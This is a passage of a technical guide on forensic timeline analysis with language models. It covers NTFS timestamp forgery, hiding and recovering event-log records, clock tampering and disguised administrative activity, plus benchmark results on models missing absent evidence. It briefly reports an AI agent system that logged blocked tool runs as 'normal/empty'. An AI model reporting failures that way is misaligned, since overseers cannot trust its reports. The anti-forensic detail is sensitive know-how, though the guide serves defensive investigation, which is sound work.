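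A model that reads only the sorted list inherits its errors. Suppose an analyst gives a model every entry from midnight to 08:00 on 3 June 2026. The program's backdated creation entry is dated five years before that window, so the model can detect the program's arrival only if the list includes another record of it. A timeline can easily lack such a record. In an example from SANS, a security training organisation, an examiner had to rebuild a timeline with a different parser to include a second set of file times.

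Time zones cause similar problems. If the tool misreads the router's time zone by two hours, the transfer at 01:55 may appear at 23:55, before the intruder's login at 00:52. The model cannot correct this unless it also receives the original value and the router's settings.

### Four notions of time and order

A timeline puts times with different meanings in one column. Heinzl and Nissl distinguish four notions that investigators need to keep apart:

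| Notion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event time | When an action happened, according to the clock of the system that recorded it | The server records a login at 00:52 |
| Observation time | When the record reached the system that collects it | A log server receives the login record a few seconds later |
| File metadata time | A time stored with a file | The program's creation date in 2021 |
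| Causal order | An order that follows from how events depend on each other | A process must start before it can open a connection |

A delayed record can have a correct event time but a late observation time. Sorting by observation time would then put it in the wrong place in the sequence, even though nobody tampered with it.

Comparing event times from two machines also requires a limit on how wrong each clock can be. If one clock is off by at most δ₁ and the other by at most δ₂, the event recorded at t₁ certainly came before the one recorded at t₂ only if

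t₂ − t₁ > δ₁ + δ₂

The server's timestamp for the program's creation is 01:42, and the router's timestamp for the start of the transfer is 01:55. The 13-minute difference shows that the program was created before the transfer started if each clock is accurate to within a minute, but not if the server's clock could be off by 15 minutes. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% of the clocks were within 10 seconds of a reference clock.

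Even a certain order does not establish a cause. The program may have arrived before the transfer without having sent the data.

### The two sets of times in NTFS

NTFS, the standard Windows file system, keeps an index called the Master File Table, which holds two sets of four times for each file. The *standard times*, stored in $STANDARD_INFORMATION, record when the file was created, when its contents were last modified, when it was last accessed, and when its index entry last changed. The *file-name times*, stored in $FILE_NAME, have the same four labels but follow different rules.

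File properties in Windows show the standard times, and a program can set these times directly. Windows provides no direct way to set the file-name times, so they are useful for comparison. Bouma, Jonker and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Timelines*, measured how ordinary operations affect both sets on versions of Windows from XP to 11 and found no differences between versions, file sizes or file types.

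| Operation | Standard times | File-name times |
|---|---|---|
| Create a file | All four show the current time | All four show the current time |
| Edit its contents | Modified and entry-changed times update | No change |
| Rename it or move it within a volume | Entry-changed time updates | Take the previous standard times |
| Copy it to a new file | Modified time comes from the original, and the other three show the current time | All four show the current time |
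| Move it from another volume | Created and modified times come from the original, and the other two show the current time | All four show the current time |

A volume is a disk or partition with its own file system. The systems in the table do not update a file's access time every time someone opens it. Windows can update it each time, depending on its settings.

Bouma and colleagues use these rules to work backwards. Suppose a file's standard times for creation, modification, entry change and access are 10, 12, 13 and 10, and its file-name times are 10, 12, 11 and 10. A rename at time 13 would explain both sets, since renaming copies the old standard times into the file-name times. The standard times before the rename would then have been 10, 12, 11 and 10, which fit a file created at 10 and edited between 11 and 12. The researchers' software repeats this reasoning to list every history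 that fits, until the surviving times contain too little information to go further.

An intruder who falsifies a file's standard times can then copy the false values to its file-name times by renaming or moving the file. Agreement between the two sets therefore does not prove that a date is genuine.

### Innocent explanations for the program's date

The program's standard creation time is in 2021, and its file-name creation time is in 2026. A move from another volume explains this difference, but an ordinary copy does not, because copying gives the new file a current creation time. An administrator could have created the program on another disk in 2021 and moved it to the server at 01:42:17. Bouma and colleagues' software would not flag the file then, because it suggests forgery only when no ordinary operation fits the timestamps.

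The other standard times can help. Moving a file from another volume sets its entry-changed time to the time of the move. If that time is also in 2021 while the file-name creation time is in 2026, none of the ordinary operations that Bouma and colleagues measured can explain the combination. A tool that sets all four standard times could explain it. Software that restores a backup might also set them, so investigators should check whether any was running.

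The missing fraction of a second is another clue. NTFS records time in units of 100 nanoseconds, so about one genuine timestamp in ten million falls on an exact second. Bouma and colleagues regard whole seconds as a strong indication of tampering because many forgery tools cannot set anything finer. But the file systems FAT and exFAT, common on memory sticks, store creation times in hundredths of a second, so a file moved from one has about a one in a hundred chance of showing an exact second.

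By chance, a file timestamp falls on an exact hour 3,600 times less often than on a whole second. An exact hour therefore suggests that a person or a script chose the value, but the reason may be innocent. Software makers sometimes give every file in a release the same date.

Before they call the date false, investigators should look for several ordinary causes:

- *A move or a copy that preserves dates.* Some copying tools keep more of the original times than Windows does by default. The investigators should look for the original file on another disk or a network share.
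- *An archive.* ZIP files commonly store modification times in steps of two seconds, and some extraction programs restore creation times too. The archive may still be on the server or in its download records.
- *An installer.* It may apply the software maker's dates to every file it installs. Other files from the same package should then have similar dates, and the maker may be able to supply a matching copy.
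- *A restored backup.* The backup system should have its own record of the restoration.
- *File tunnelling.* If somebody deletes or renames a file and another file takes its name within 15 seconds, Windows can give the replacement the old creation time. Microsoft added this for programs that save a document by replacing it.

None of these explanations makes it likely that the program had been on the server since 2021. If the file-name times and the journal are accurate, it arrived on 3 June 2026, regardless of who chose the earlier date. A complete backup from May that the intruder could not change would be a better test than either record. If the program were missing from that backup, that would contradict the idea that it had been there for five years.

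### Other records on the same machine

NTFS and Windows also keep records that may preserve the time of a change. Palmbach and Breitinger (2020), in *Artifacts for Detecting Timestamp Manipulation in NTFS on Windows and Their Reliability*, tested five of these records on a Windows 10 virtual machine. They created four text files and changed the dates of three, using a different tool for each. They then examined the traces and tried to remove them.

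| Record | What it contains | What it showed in the test | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change journal ($UsnJrnl) | The time and type of a file change, without the old values | Changes to all three altered files | An administrator can delete it |
| File-system log ($LogFile) | Details of a file before and after a change | The old and new times of one altered file | New activity overwrites it, often within two to three hours |
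| Prefetch files | Up to eight recent times at which a program ran | All three forgery tools had run | Anyone with access can delete them individually |
| Link files | Shortcuts that Windows creates when a user opens a file | Their dates conflicted with those of the altered files | A user can delete them |
| Windows event logs | Among other events, logins and logoffs | The false dates fell when nobody was logged in | An administrator can clear them |

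The change journal gave the clearest contradiction. The altered files' own timestamps indicated that their index entries had last changed on 1 March 2019, but the journal recorded changes to the files on 2 March. At the moment of each change, it also recorded an update to the prefetch file of the tool responsible. An intruder can defeat this last check by giving the tool a legitimate program's name.

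Some attempts to remove evidence left new traces. Deleting the journal created an event in one Windows log, and clearing a log created an event that named the user who cleared it. These events are suspicious, but they do not show which dates were false. None of the five records reliably survived deliberate tampering, so Palmbach and Breitinger recommend combining them.

They also propose five rules:

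1. A file's entry-changed time should be close to its latest metadata change in the journal.
2. A link file and the file it points to should have the same entry-changed time.
3. The link file should not be older than the file it points to.
4. The link file's access time should not be later than that of the file.
5. A file's creation and modification times should fall when a user was logged in.

The last rule would produce many false alarms on a server, where services, updates and scheduled tasks create files at night when nobody is logged in. It would also flag a copied file that keeps an old modification time. Antivirus scans can update access times, which affects other comparisons. The experiment had four files and little ordinary activity on the machine, so it could not measure how often any of the rules would wrongly flag a file.

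Later research confirms that false alarms are a problem. *Forensic Detection of Timestamp Manipulation for Digital Forensic Investigation* found that journal-based methods were the most effective, but earlier versions sometimes flagged normal events as manipulation. Galhuber and Luh, in *Time for Truth*, showed that individual applications can depart from the expected rules. Investigators should therefore test any rule on the organisation's own software before using it to accuse somebody.

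In the example case, the journal has a creation record for 01:42:17. This supports the file-name time, but an ordinary move would leave much the same record. A separate metadata change several minutes later would be more informative, particularly if an unfamiliar program ran at that moment. If the journal or log has no such record, investigators first need to know whether it still covers that period.

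### False dates in documented intrusions

Many intruders falsify file times. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, cite a catalogue by MITRE, a US research organisation, that links the technique to more than a dozen groups and over 40 families of malicious software. They summarise several published cases:

- Lazarus Group, which researchers link to North Korea, copied the timestamps of the Windows calculator and Paint programs.
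- APT29, a group linked to Russia, gave its web shells the timestamps of neighbouring files. A web shell is a program that lets an intruder control a web server.
- POSHSPY, a backdoor linked to APT29, dated downloaded programs before 2013 to exploit the assumption that old files are safer.
- UPSTYLE, another backdoor, restored a file's original times after changing it.

Checking for timestamps that fall on whole seconds misses some forgeries, because a timestamp copied from a genuine file has a realistic fraction of a second. Two of the three tools in Palmbach and Breitinger's test could also set times with full precision. Code can look for copied timestamps by searching for files whose times match to the last digit, although files from one software package may match legitimately. If an intruder edits a file and then restores its old times, the journal may still contain a record that the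 contents changed after those times.

### Why tampering tends to leave traces

Vanini, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction*, studied how people falsify the order of events on a running computer. They gave ten students administrator access to a Windows 10 machine. In the scenario, a man received an email explaining that certain rhinoceros pictures were illegal, then downloaded some. The students had two weeks to make it look as if he had downloaded them before the email arrived.

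Half the students moved the email and kept the download fixed, and the other half did the reverse. They considered how many records each choice affected, which programs they knew, and whether a mail server might hold an unchanged copy that they could not reach.

All of them began with application data, such as the mailbox or browser history. Only a few went on to alter lower-level records, such as the change journal. One mistakenly gave all the timestamps the same value, and others missed some of the file times. Changing a date in a database could also leave its rows out of chronological order.

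The researchers call contradictions in the falsified data *first-order traces* and evidence of the tampering itself *second-order traces*. A tool may remove every contradiction from a file's dates but leave a record that it ran. Three students tried to avoid such traces by choosing tools that would attract less attention, and two largely ignored them. The other five repeatedly removed traces of their own work, but each removal created more traces, which one student called a "chain of issues".

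This gives investigators a reason to look beyond the file that appears in the alert. The students most often neglected low-level records, row order and copies on other machines. How hard an artifact is to falsify also matters. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2024) proposes a framework for rating this.

The study did not measure how many of the forgeries an examiner would detect. Its participants were students playing the role of an ordinary user, and most were more familiar with Linux than Windows. An experienced intruder may have less time on a machine but bring a tested program that makes all the changes automatically.

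### When the system clock is wrong

An intruder can also change the server's clock instead of the file's timestamps. Suppose the intruder set the clock to March 2021, created the program and then restored the correct time. All eight of the file's timestamps would show 2021, and so would the journal, which uses the same clock. Comparing these records would reveal no contradictions.

The journal could still reveal the clock change, because each new record gets a higher sequence number. If the times run from 2026 to 2021 and back to 2026 while the sequence numbers keep rising, the clock was set back and then forward again. In the example case, the file-name times and the journal both show 2026, so a temporary clock change does not explain the 2021 date.

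Investigators must still check that the clock was right at 01:42:17. They can do this with *time anchors*, events whose time they know independently. *Was the clock correct?* (Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2024) examines this method using artifacts from four Windows disk images. If the server recorded the intruder's login at 00:52:30 and a remote-access gateway with a reliable clock recorded it at 00:52:10, the server's clock was 20 seconds fast at that point. A second anchor from shortly after 03:10, when the server's log resumes, would show whether the difference had changed.

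If both anchors give 20 seconds, the clock probably ran normally between them. But an intruder could have changed and restored it within those two hours, so an anchor closer to 01:42 would be better. Anchors also need an independent clock. A timestamp from another machine is less useful if both machines synchronise with the same faulty time server, or if an intruder has attacked the synchronisation.

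Clocks drift and malfunction, so a wrong clock does not by itself show tampering. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose detecting clock changes on Android devices by comparing times from the device's clock with times from external sources.

### Compile dates inside programs

Investigators also often use the *compile date*, a field in a Windows program's header that is supposed to show when a developer turned the source code into a runnable program. It is separate from the file-system times, so copying the program does not change it. Malware authors falsify it to hide when they developed a program or how it relates to other programs.

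Raff and Kapoor, who work for the security company CrowdStrike, compared compile dates with the dates on which an online scanning service first received the files. Their dataset contained nearly 2.9 million programs, about half of them malicious. They called a compile date "obviously bad" if it met any of these conditions:

- The field contained zero.
- The date was more than a day after the service first received the file.
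- The date was before 1995, or in 2030 or later.
- Exactly the same time, to the second, appeared in at least 1,000 files.

In the main test set, 48% of malicious files and 33% of harmless files had an obviously bad date, so a bad date is weak evidence on its own. If an investigator thinks a program has a 10% chance of being malicious, finding such a date raises the probability to only about 14% at these rates.

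Files can have wrong dates even when nobody intended to mislead. Some developers set the date to a constant value so that the same source code always produces an identical file. Others compile programs on a virtual machine that returns to an old saved state, including its clock, before each use. A virus that infects an existing program may also corrupt the date field.

In the example case, a compile date from May 2026 would conflict with a file creation date in 2021, because nobody could have stored the program before it existed. A compile date from 2020 would fit a genuine 2021 file, but an intruder could also have chosen that date, and it would not show when the program reached the server.

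Raff and Kapoor also tested whether machine learning could detect or correct the dates, using specialised classifiers and neural networks rather than language models. One model recognised obviously bad dates from the rest of the file. Given one bad and one acceptable date at random, it would rank the bad one as more suspicious 99.4% of the time.

Estimating the true date was much harder. The most accurate model on the main test set had an average error of 149 days in predicting when the service first received a file, although the whole dataset covered little more than a year. No model could sort the files into a useful chronological order. A model that correctly rejects a date may therefore have no reliable replacement for it, so an investigator should treat the true date as unknown unless another record supplies it.

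### What tests of language models on timelines measure

Research on timeline analysis with language models has only recently begun to use standard tests. Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon proposed an evaluation method in 2025 and tried it on ChatGPT. They recommended BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words in a model's answer with those in a reference answer. The GenDFIR project retrieves relevant events from an incident and gives them to a small Llama model, which writes an analysis of the timeline.

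It is unclear whether either evaluation included falsified times, so neither shows that a model will detect timestomping. Measures of word overlap can also hide the most important mistake, which is accepting a false date. Suppose the reference answer is "The program was created on 3 June 2026 at 01:42:17", and the model writes "The program was created on 14 March 2021 at 09:00:00". If each time counts as one word, six of the ten words match, so the answer would receive partial credit.

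A useful test would score the model's answer about the date separately. It would include a backdated program and a harmless one moved from another volume, and both would show the same contradiction between their two sets of timestamps. The model would have to find the record that distinguishes the two programs or state that the evidence does not distinguish them.

### What code should compare and what to leave to the model

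Comparing timestamps is exact work that ordinary code can do the same way every time. A language model may misread a digit, overlook one entry among thousands or apply a rule inconsistently. Before the model sees the timeline, code should:

1. Convert every time to one time zone, while keeping the original value, its precision and its source.
2. Label each entry as an event time, observation time or file metadata time.
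3. Compare all eight NTFS times with each other and with the operations that could have produced them.
4. Compare the file's times with the change journal, file-system log, execution traces and any earlier backup.
5. Flag whole seconds and exact duplicates, without treating either as proof.
6. Check that times and sequence numbers increase together.
7. Calculate whether clock error could reverse the order of two events.

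The code should add its results to the night's timeline even when the file date is years outside it. For the program in the example case, it could report: "Standard creation time is 1,907 days earlier than file-name creation time. A move from another volume could cause this. No matching source file has been found yet." It should not label the file "timestomped", since a move could explain the gap, or "date available", which would hide the discrepancy.

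The model can then help with the parts that have no fixed rule. It can suggest which installer or archive might explain the date, search the organisation's documentation for a planned change, and list the records that would distinguish an innocent explanation from a malicious one. It should not decide alone that an explanation is true, because models in Canale's triage tests often cited the right records and still reached the wrong conclusion.

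The model also needs the original records so that it can detect when a rule does not fit. For example, the documentation may show that the software restores old dates. A person should check any such exception before the team adds it to the code, because an intruder could have written any documentation that came from the compromised server.

Based on the evidence so far, the model could write that the program probably reached the server at 01:42:17 on 3 June 2026, according to its file-name times and the change journal. It could add that the 2021 date conflicts with those records and that the investigators have not yet ruled out a move from another volume. To state that the intruder changed the date, the model would need more evidence, such as an entry-changed time that no ordinary operation can explain or a trace of the tool used to change the date.

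## Finding deleted and edited log records

The server's log in the example case has no entries from 01:10 to 03:10. The file system recorded the program's creation at 01:42:17, so the machine was running for at least part of that time. An intruder may have caused the gap, but a fault could leave the same gap. To tell the two apart, investigators need to know what each kind of tampering does to a log.

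| What the intruder does | Traces that may remain | Innocent causes of similar traces |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the whole log | An event naming the account used, and no older records | An administrator freeing space |
| Stops the logger | Stop and restart events, with unbroken record numbers across the gap | A shutdown, a crash or a full disk |
| Removes selected records | Missing record numbers, leftover data in the file, or copies elsewhere | File damage |
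| Alters a record's content | A failed checksum, or a difference from a copy elsewhere | File damage |

The log still contains the 00:52 login, so the intruder probably did not clear all of it. The remaining possibilities are a stopped logger, removed records or a fault.

### Windows event logs

Windows keeps several event logs, including one for security events such as logins. Each record has a number, normally one higher than the last, so a gap suggests a missing record. Each log file also contains checksums, which are values calculated from the stored data to detect accidental damage. An intruder can edit the data and recalculate the checksums, as with a hash chain that has no checkpoint stored elsewhere.

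Windows records event 1102 when someone clears the security log, and normally records event 104 in the system log when someone clears any other log. Neither event shows what the cleared log contained, and the intruder may have stolen the account named in the event.

Stopping the logging service in the normal way produces event 1100, but so does an ordinary shutdown. Investigators should check whether the machine restarted at that time. If an intruder crashes or freezes the service instead, the event may be missing. The record numbers have no gap in either case, because the service assigns none while it is not working.

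An intruder can also leave the service running and change the audit policy, which determines the kinds of events Windows records. The log keeps growing but might, for example, contain no new logins. Windows normally records the policy change as event 4719.

An edited record is harder to find than a deleted one because the number of records stays the same. If an intruder replaces the account name in a login record, investigators need another record of that login to compare it with, such as one on the server that checked the password.

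### Recovering hidden records

A careful intruder can remove a record without leaving a gap in the record numbers. Fox-IT's *Detection and recovery of NSA’s covered up tracks* (2017) analyses eventlogedit, a tool that does this. It is part of DanderSpritz, an intrusion toolkit attributed to the NSA and leaked by a group called The Shadow Brokers.

Each record in a Windows event log begins with a header containing its size, number and time. Suppose records 101, 102 and 103 take up 800, 600 and 700 bytes. To hide record 102, eventlogedit changes the stated size of record 101 from 800 to 1,400 bytes, so that it covers both records. It then renumbers record 103 as 102 and recalculates the checksums. A log viewer displays the message in record 101, ignores the remaining bytes and moves on to the next record.

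The record numbers are now continuous and the checksums are correct, but the hidden record is still in the file with its original number, time and message. Fox-IT wrote a program that searches the excess data for such records and restores them. The program also works when an intruder has hidden several records in a row, or the first record in the file.

Every viewer the company tested failed to show the hidden record. Text exported from such a viewer will also omit it, so a language model given only that text cannot find the record. A program must therefore examine the original file first and pass any recovered records to the model, marked as recovered.

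A central log server may hold a copy of the hidden record. Its copies of later records should also have higher numbers than the same records in the edited log. In this example, record 103 would be number 102 on the compromised machine but still 103 on the log server.

Fox-IT warned that an advanced intruder will probably compromise the log server first. It also expected the NSA to change its tools after the leak, so a clean result rules out only this method. If an intruder overwrites the hidden data or rebuilds the file, the program has nothing to recover.

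### Linux and cloud logs

Linux systems traditionally keep login history in a file called wtmp. Its records have a fixed size but no sequence numbers or checksums, so an intruder can delete one without leaving a gap. Investigators can compare wtmp with the separate record of each user's last login and with the authentication log. A session that appears in only one of these sources needs an explanation.

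Many Linux systems also have a system journal, which gives each entry a sequence number, a clock time and the time since the machine started. Missing numbers can reveal deleted entries, but the journal may spread one sequence across several files. Investigators who collect only some of those files will see gaps even if nobody deleted anything. The journal can also drop messages when a program sends too many, and it normally records how many.

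In a cloud service, an intruder with enough permissions can switch off an audit trail, delete it or narrow what it records. Narrowing is easy to overlook because the trail still produces records. It might still record the creation of new machines but not who reads stored files. Investigators should look for changes to the trail's settings and count each type of event separately. Amazon Web Services keeps a separate 90-day history of administrative requests, which survives if someone deletes the trail.

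### Documented cases

Intruders have used several of these methods in recent years. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 advisory in which US agencies and their partners documented selective log deletion by Volt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese state. In the paper's large set of simulated attacks, investigators needed at least two records to establish 70.1% of the actions, so deleting one could break the proof. But they could establish 63.4% of the actions from more than one combination of records, and an intruder would have to break every combination to hide such an action.

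Other intruders stop devices from creating records at all. The anti-forensics survey by Schneider and colleagues includes an early term for this approach, "data contraception". In 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described LINE VIPER, malicious software for Cisco firewalls that can suppress log messages. A central log server won't have copies of the suppressed messages, because the firewall never sends them.

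In February 2026, government agencies responded to attacks on Cisco equipment that manages connections between company sites. According to the security company Triskele Labs, the official guide to finding these intruders lists missing or unusually small logs, an emptied log directory, cleared command histories and signs that someone disrupted external logging. NSA's *Exploitation of Cisco SD-WAN appliances* (2026) recommends forwarding logs to a remote server.

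### Why models overlook missing records

A model can compare a false timestamp with other evidence, but a deleted record leaves nothing in the text to compare. The remaining records can still form a coherent account.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested the simplest version of this problem by giving 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asking what was missing. The best model scored 71.2% on average, on a measure that penalises both missed deletions and false reports. No model scored above 40% on changes to computer code.

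Three of the models also looked for inserted lines and found them much more easily than missing ones, scoring about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for an investigator looking for one deleted record. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by an average of 35.7%. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism handles gaps poorly because they contain nothing to attend to.

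These models are old, and a simple program can compare two files exactly. Investigators usually face a harder problem because they have no original. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a similar situation in medicine, in which models checked a clinical note against the consultation transcript it was written from. They measured how often a model scored a flawed note below the correct version, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Eight designs scored 0.79–0.94 when the note contained added or altered information, but only 0.50–0.63 when a fact was missing.

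Changing the wording of the prompt or taking a vote did not solve the problem. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each appeared in the note helped. One version of this method found 36.9% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of correct notes. Another found 24.6%, with 2.7% false alarms. Both failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so difficulty with omissions may be more a weakness of models than of people.

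Security investigators can copy this method by listing the records that an event should have produced. A remote login, for instance, should normally appear in the server's security log, the remote-access gateway's log and the network records. The model can then check each source and report any missing records.

### When an empty search means "no"

An empty search proves little unless the log is complete, and a log can be complete for one question but not for another. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, therefore set two conditions. Let S(q) be everything the question covers, and S(E) everything the evidence covers. An empty search justifies the answer "no" only if:

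- the evidence is complete for S(E), and
- S(q) ⊆ S(E), meaning that everything the question covers lies within S(E).

A complete log from one server covering 00:00 to 01:10 can't show whether someone logged in at 02:00 or logged in to a different server.

The researchers tested three small models on pairs of examples with the same question and facts. The two examples in each pair differed only in their description of what the records covered, so the right answer was "no" for one and "unknown" for the other.

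| Model | Answered "no" when the records could not support it | Answered "unknown" when the records supported "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% |

The models did especially badly when the text only implied that records were incomplete. In those cases, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" 24.7% of the time and Haiku 13.1%, while Gemma never did. Explaining the rule and asking Qwen to check its answer reduced unsupported "no" answers to 8.8% but raised unnecessary "unknown" answers to 42.3%.

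When Min and colleagues asked the models to describe the scope of the question and the evidence before answering, the first mistake was most often in describing what the evidence covered. Larger models may do better, but a program can supply much of that information so that models don't have to guess it.

### A test with deleted attack records

Wang and colleagues ran the closest test in security. They reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports and hid them among 16.4 million log records. In one condition, they deleted enough records that a chosen attack step could not be established. In a control condition, they deleted the same number of harmless records.

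The review covered 56 reports by one model, MiniMax-M3, working in four agent systems. When the evidence of a chosen step was deleted, 21 of 28 reports did not mention the step. In the control condition, where the evidence remained, 18 of 28 also omitted it. A step's absence from a report is therefore weak evidence that someone deleted the records of it. Seven reports described the step but cited incomplete evidence, and five of those included a detail that the records did not support.

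In the wider tests, 11 models retrieved enough evidence for an average of 44.3% of the attack actions that the available records could establish, but cited enough in their reports for only 25.0%. The strongest model, GPT-6-Astra, retrieved enough for 80.3% with full logs, but it also omitted some of what it found from its reports. Reviewers should check the agent's search results before concluding that a record is missing from the log.

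Some agents handled missing sources well. When investigating one attack, GPT-5.6-Sol used only network records, and its searches for activity inside the machines returned nothing. It did not take this as proof that the alerts were false, and it presented possible data theft as a hypothesis. It had been told that an empty result did not establish a false alarm, and it had a list of the available sources. In another case, an agent using MiniMax-M3 searched for unavailable web logs and never retrieved the evidence that remained in another source.

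### Giving the model a record of what is missing

Tools such as eventlogedit renumber the remaining records after deleting some, so no record numbers are missing. The search tool suggested earlier, which reports missing record numbers to the model, will not detect these deletions unless it also checks for other signs.

A *heartbeat* is a short message that a machine sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. Heartbeats should pass through the same logger as ordinary records, because otherwise they may continue after an intruder stops the logger. An intruder who controls the machine can send false heartbeats, so their arrival does not prove that the log is complete.

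Counting log records by source and event type can reveal a narrowed audit trail or a changed policy. The program should compare these counts with those from the same hours on similar days, because servers are often less active at night.

Records can also arrive late. Heinzl and Nissl explain that a search of a past period is final only when no more records from that period can arrive. If records can take up to 30 minutes to reach the log server, a search covering the period up to 03:10 is provisional until 03:40.

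In the example case, suppose the server's logger normally sends a heartbeat to another machine every five minutes. The model could receive this summary:

| Source | Expected from 01:10 to 03:10 | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Server's event log | About 12 records | None |
| Record numbers | No missing numbers | 48,210 before the gap and 48,211 after it |
| Heartbeats | 24 | None |
| File-system journal | A record of each file change | The program's creation at 01:42:17 |
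| Router | A record of each outgoing connection | 41 GB sent from 01:55 to 02:50 |

The unbroken record numbers are consistent with a stopped logger, but also with someone deleting records and renumbering the rest. The missing heartbeats make it more likely that the logger stopped or that the connection to the other machine broke. If all 24 heartbeats had arrived, later deletion would be more likely, because an intruder on the server could not remove heartbeats already stored on the other machine.

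The search tool must also distinguish an empty result from a failed search. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI agent system whose sandbox blocked its forensic tools for weeks. The tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as "normal/empty". A better tool would report "access denied" or "source unavailable".

Models may also try to fill gaps in the logs. *SherAgent* (2026) presents an investigation system that infers missing details from older records and restores missing connections from file paths and command lines. The results can suggest useful searches, but an intruder may have written those paths and commands. The system should label each restored detail or connection as an inference.

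### How surprising two silent hours are

If the server writes records independently and at random, averaging 6 an hour, the probability that it writes none in *t* hours is e^(−6*t*). For two hours, this is e^−12, or about 6 in a million.

That figure applies to one period chosen in advance. The server would write about 52,560 records in a year, and a gap longer than two hours could follow any of them. The expected number of such gaps is 52,560 × e^−12, or about 0.32 a year. A company with 100 similar servers should expect about 32 a year by chance. An investigator who searches all those logs for gaps will probably find one, even if nobody has tampered with them.

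Records also tend to arrive in bursts. One login may produce six records within a few seconds. If the server averages one such burst an hour, the probability of two silent hours rises to e^−2, or about 14%. The probability also rises on quiet nights. If the average after midnight falls to 1.5 independent records an hour, it is e^−3, or about 5%.

The server's history gives a more realistic estimate. Suppose its log had no two-hour gap during these hours on any of the previous 90 nights. If those nights were similar and independent, the 95% upper limit for the probability of such a gap is about 3.3%. The gap is therefore unusual, but 90 nights are too few to show that its probability is as low as 6 in a million.

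Restarts and faults can leave a gap in a log no matter how many records the server normally writes. A restart usually lasts minutes and should leave startup events, so it would rarely explain a two-hour gap. Log rotation, in which the system closes one file and starts another, can make records seem missing if investigators collect only the newest file. A failed rotation can also stop a program from writing records until someone restarts the program. A collector fault may affect several machines at once, so investigators should check whether other servers' logs have a gap at the same time.

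Short retention periods can remove even more evidence. In Wang and colleagues' tests, keeping only the last four to eight hours of records, depending on the source, left enough evidence for 65.3% of attack actions, compared with 97.3% with the full logs.

Even if a gap in the log is very unlikely to be due to chance, investigators still have to compare tampering with a fault. Suppose faults leave the log empty in one of every 1,000 such periods, and an intruder on the server would leave it empty 30% of the time. If other evidence suggests a 10% chance that an intruder was present, the probability that an intruder caused the gap is about 97%. If the chance of an intruder is only 1 in 10,000, that probability is about 3%.

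These inputs are invented, and investigators rarely know the real values precisely, so they should not let a model conclude from e^−12 that tampering is almost certain. In the example, the model could report that the event log has no records for two hours during which the machine created a program, and that the missing heartbeats suggest a logging or connection failure. To attribute that failure to the intruder, investigators would need further evidence, such as a command that stopped the logger.

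## Checking activity that looks like routine administration

The scheduled task in the example case is named like a backup job and cites a change ticket. Real backups run at night, use privileged accounts and move large amounts of data, so 41 GB leaving the network at two in the morning would be consistent with a backup. An intruder who disguises a theft this way puts an innocent explanation in place before the investigation starts.

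Intruders make malicious activity look like routine administration in two main ways. One is masquerading, in which they give a malicious file, task or account a false label. The other is living off the land, in which they use the system's own genuine tools for malicious purposes.

### Familiar names and false descriptions

MITRE's *Masquerading* (2017), an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue of intruders' methods, covers any object whose name or location somebody manipulates to escape notice. Scheduled tasks and background services suit this well because whoever creates one also writes its name and description. MITRE's *Masquerading* (2020) entry on tasks and services lists dozens of cases, including these:

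- Operators of the Maze ransomware created tasks named after Windows and Chrome security updates.
- Shamoon, a program that destroys data, installed a service whose description claimed that it protected the computer's clock against attacks. Newer versions used a service name that misspelled "maintenance".
- The group APT41 changed legitimate scheduled tasks so that they ran malicious code.
- The Black Basta ransomware deleted the Windows fax service and created its own under the same name.

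APT41's method is harder to notice than a new task, since administrators may have seen the altered task's name on the server for years.

Some intruders choose names that only the victim would recognise. According to MITRE's *Masquerading* (2020) entry on names and locations, attackers in the Operation Digital Eye campaign tailored file names to the victim organisation. In the 2025 attacks on Poland, intruders named rules on a network device after an institution already listed in the device's configuration. A language model's training may cover the standard Windows task names, but the model can check names against a company's own naming habits only if somebody supplies them.

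According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, version 19 of ATT&CK split the category Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Masquerading now belongs to Stealth, which MITRE limits to methods that leave security controls and monitoring intact. By that definition, disguising the backup task counts as Stealth, but stopping the server's logger does not. Searches of older reports by category need to account for this change, and models that learned from those reports may still use the old category.

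### Genuine tools and stolen accounts

*Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), by CISA and partner agencies, explains why it works for intruders to "live off the land" by using a system's built-in tools. These tools have valid signatures and known hashes, which can mislead defenders into thinking they are safe no matter who runs them. Intruders who use them also leave few of the usual warning signs, such as the hash of a known malicious program.

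CISA's red teams, which attack networks with the owners' permission, often use publicly known versions of these techniques, and defenders rarely detect them. Many of the organisations had no record of normal activity to compare the attacks with. Others had granted broad exceptions for PsExec, a tool that runs programs on other machines, because their administrators used it every day. Security staff often work apart from the IT staff who could tell them whether a job is legitimate.

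Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state group mentioned earlier, makes its intrusions look like routine administration. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* describes how it studies a network, its key IT staff and its users' typical behaviour before breaking in. The group relies on valid administrator accounts and built-in tools, and rarely uses malware. In one incident, it extracted records of successful logins, apparently to learn when people log in. In some cases, it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so that it wouldn't trigger alerts. CISA and its partners found signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

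### Why "routine" is usually the right answer

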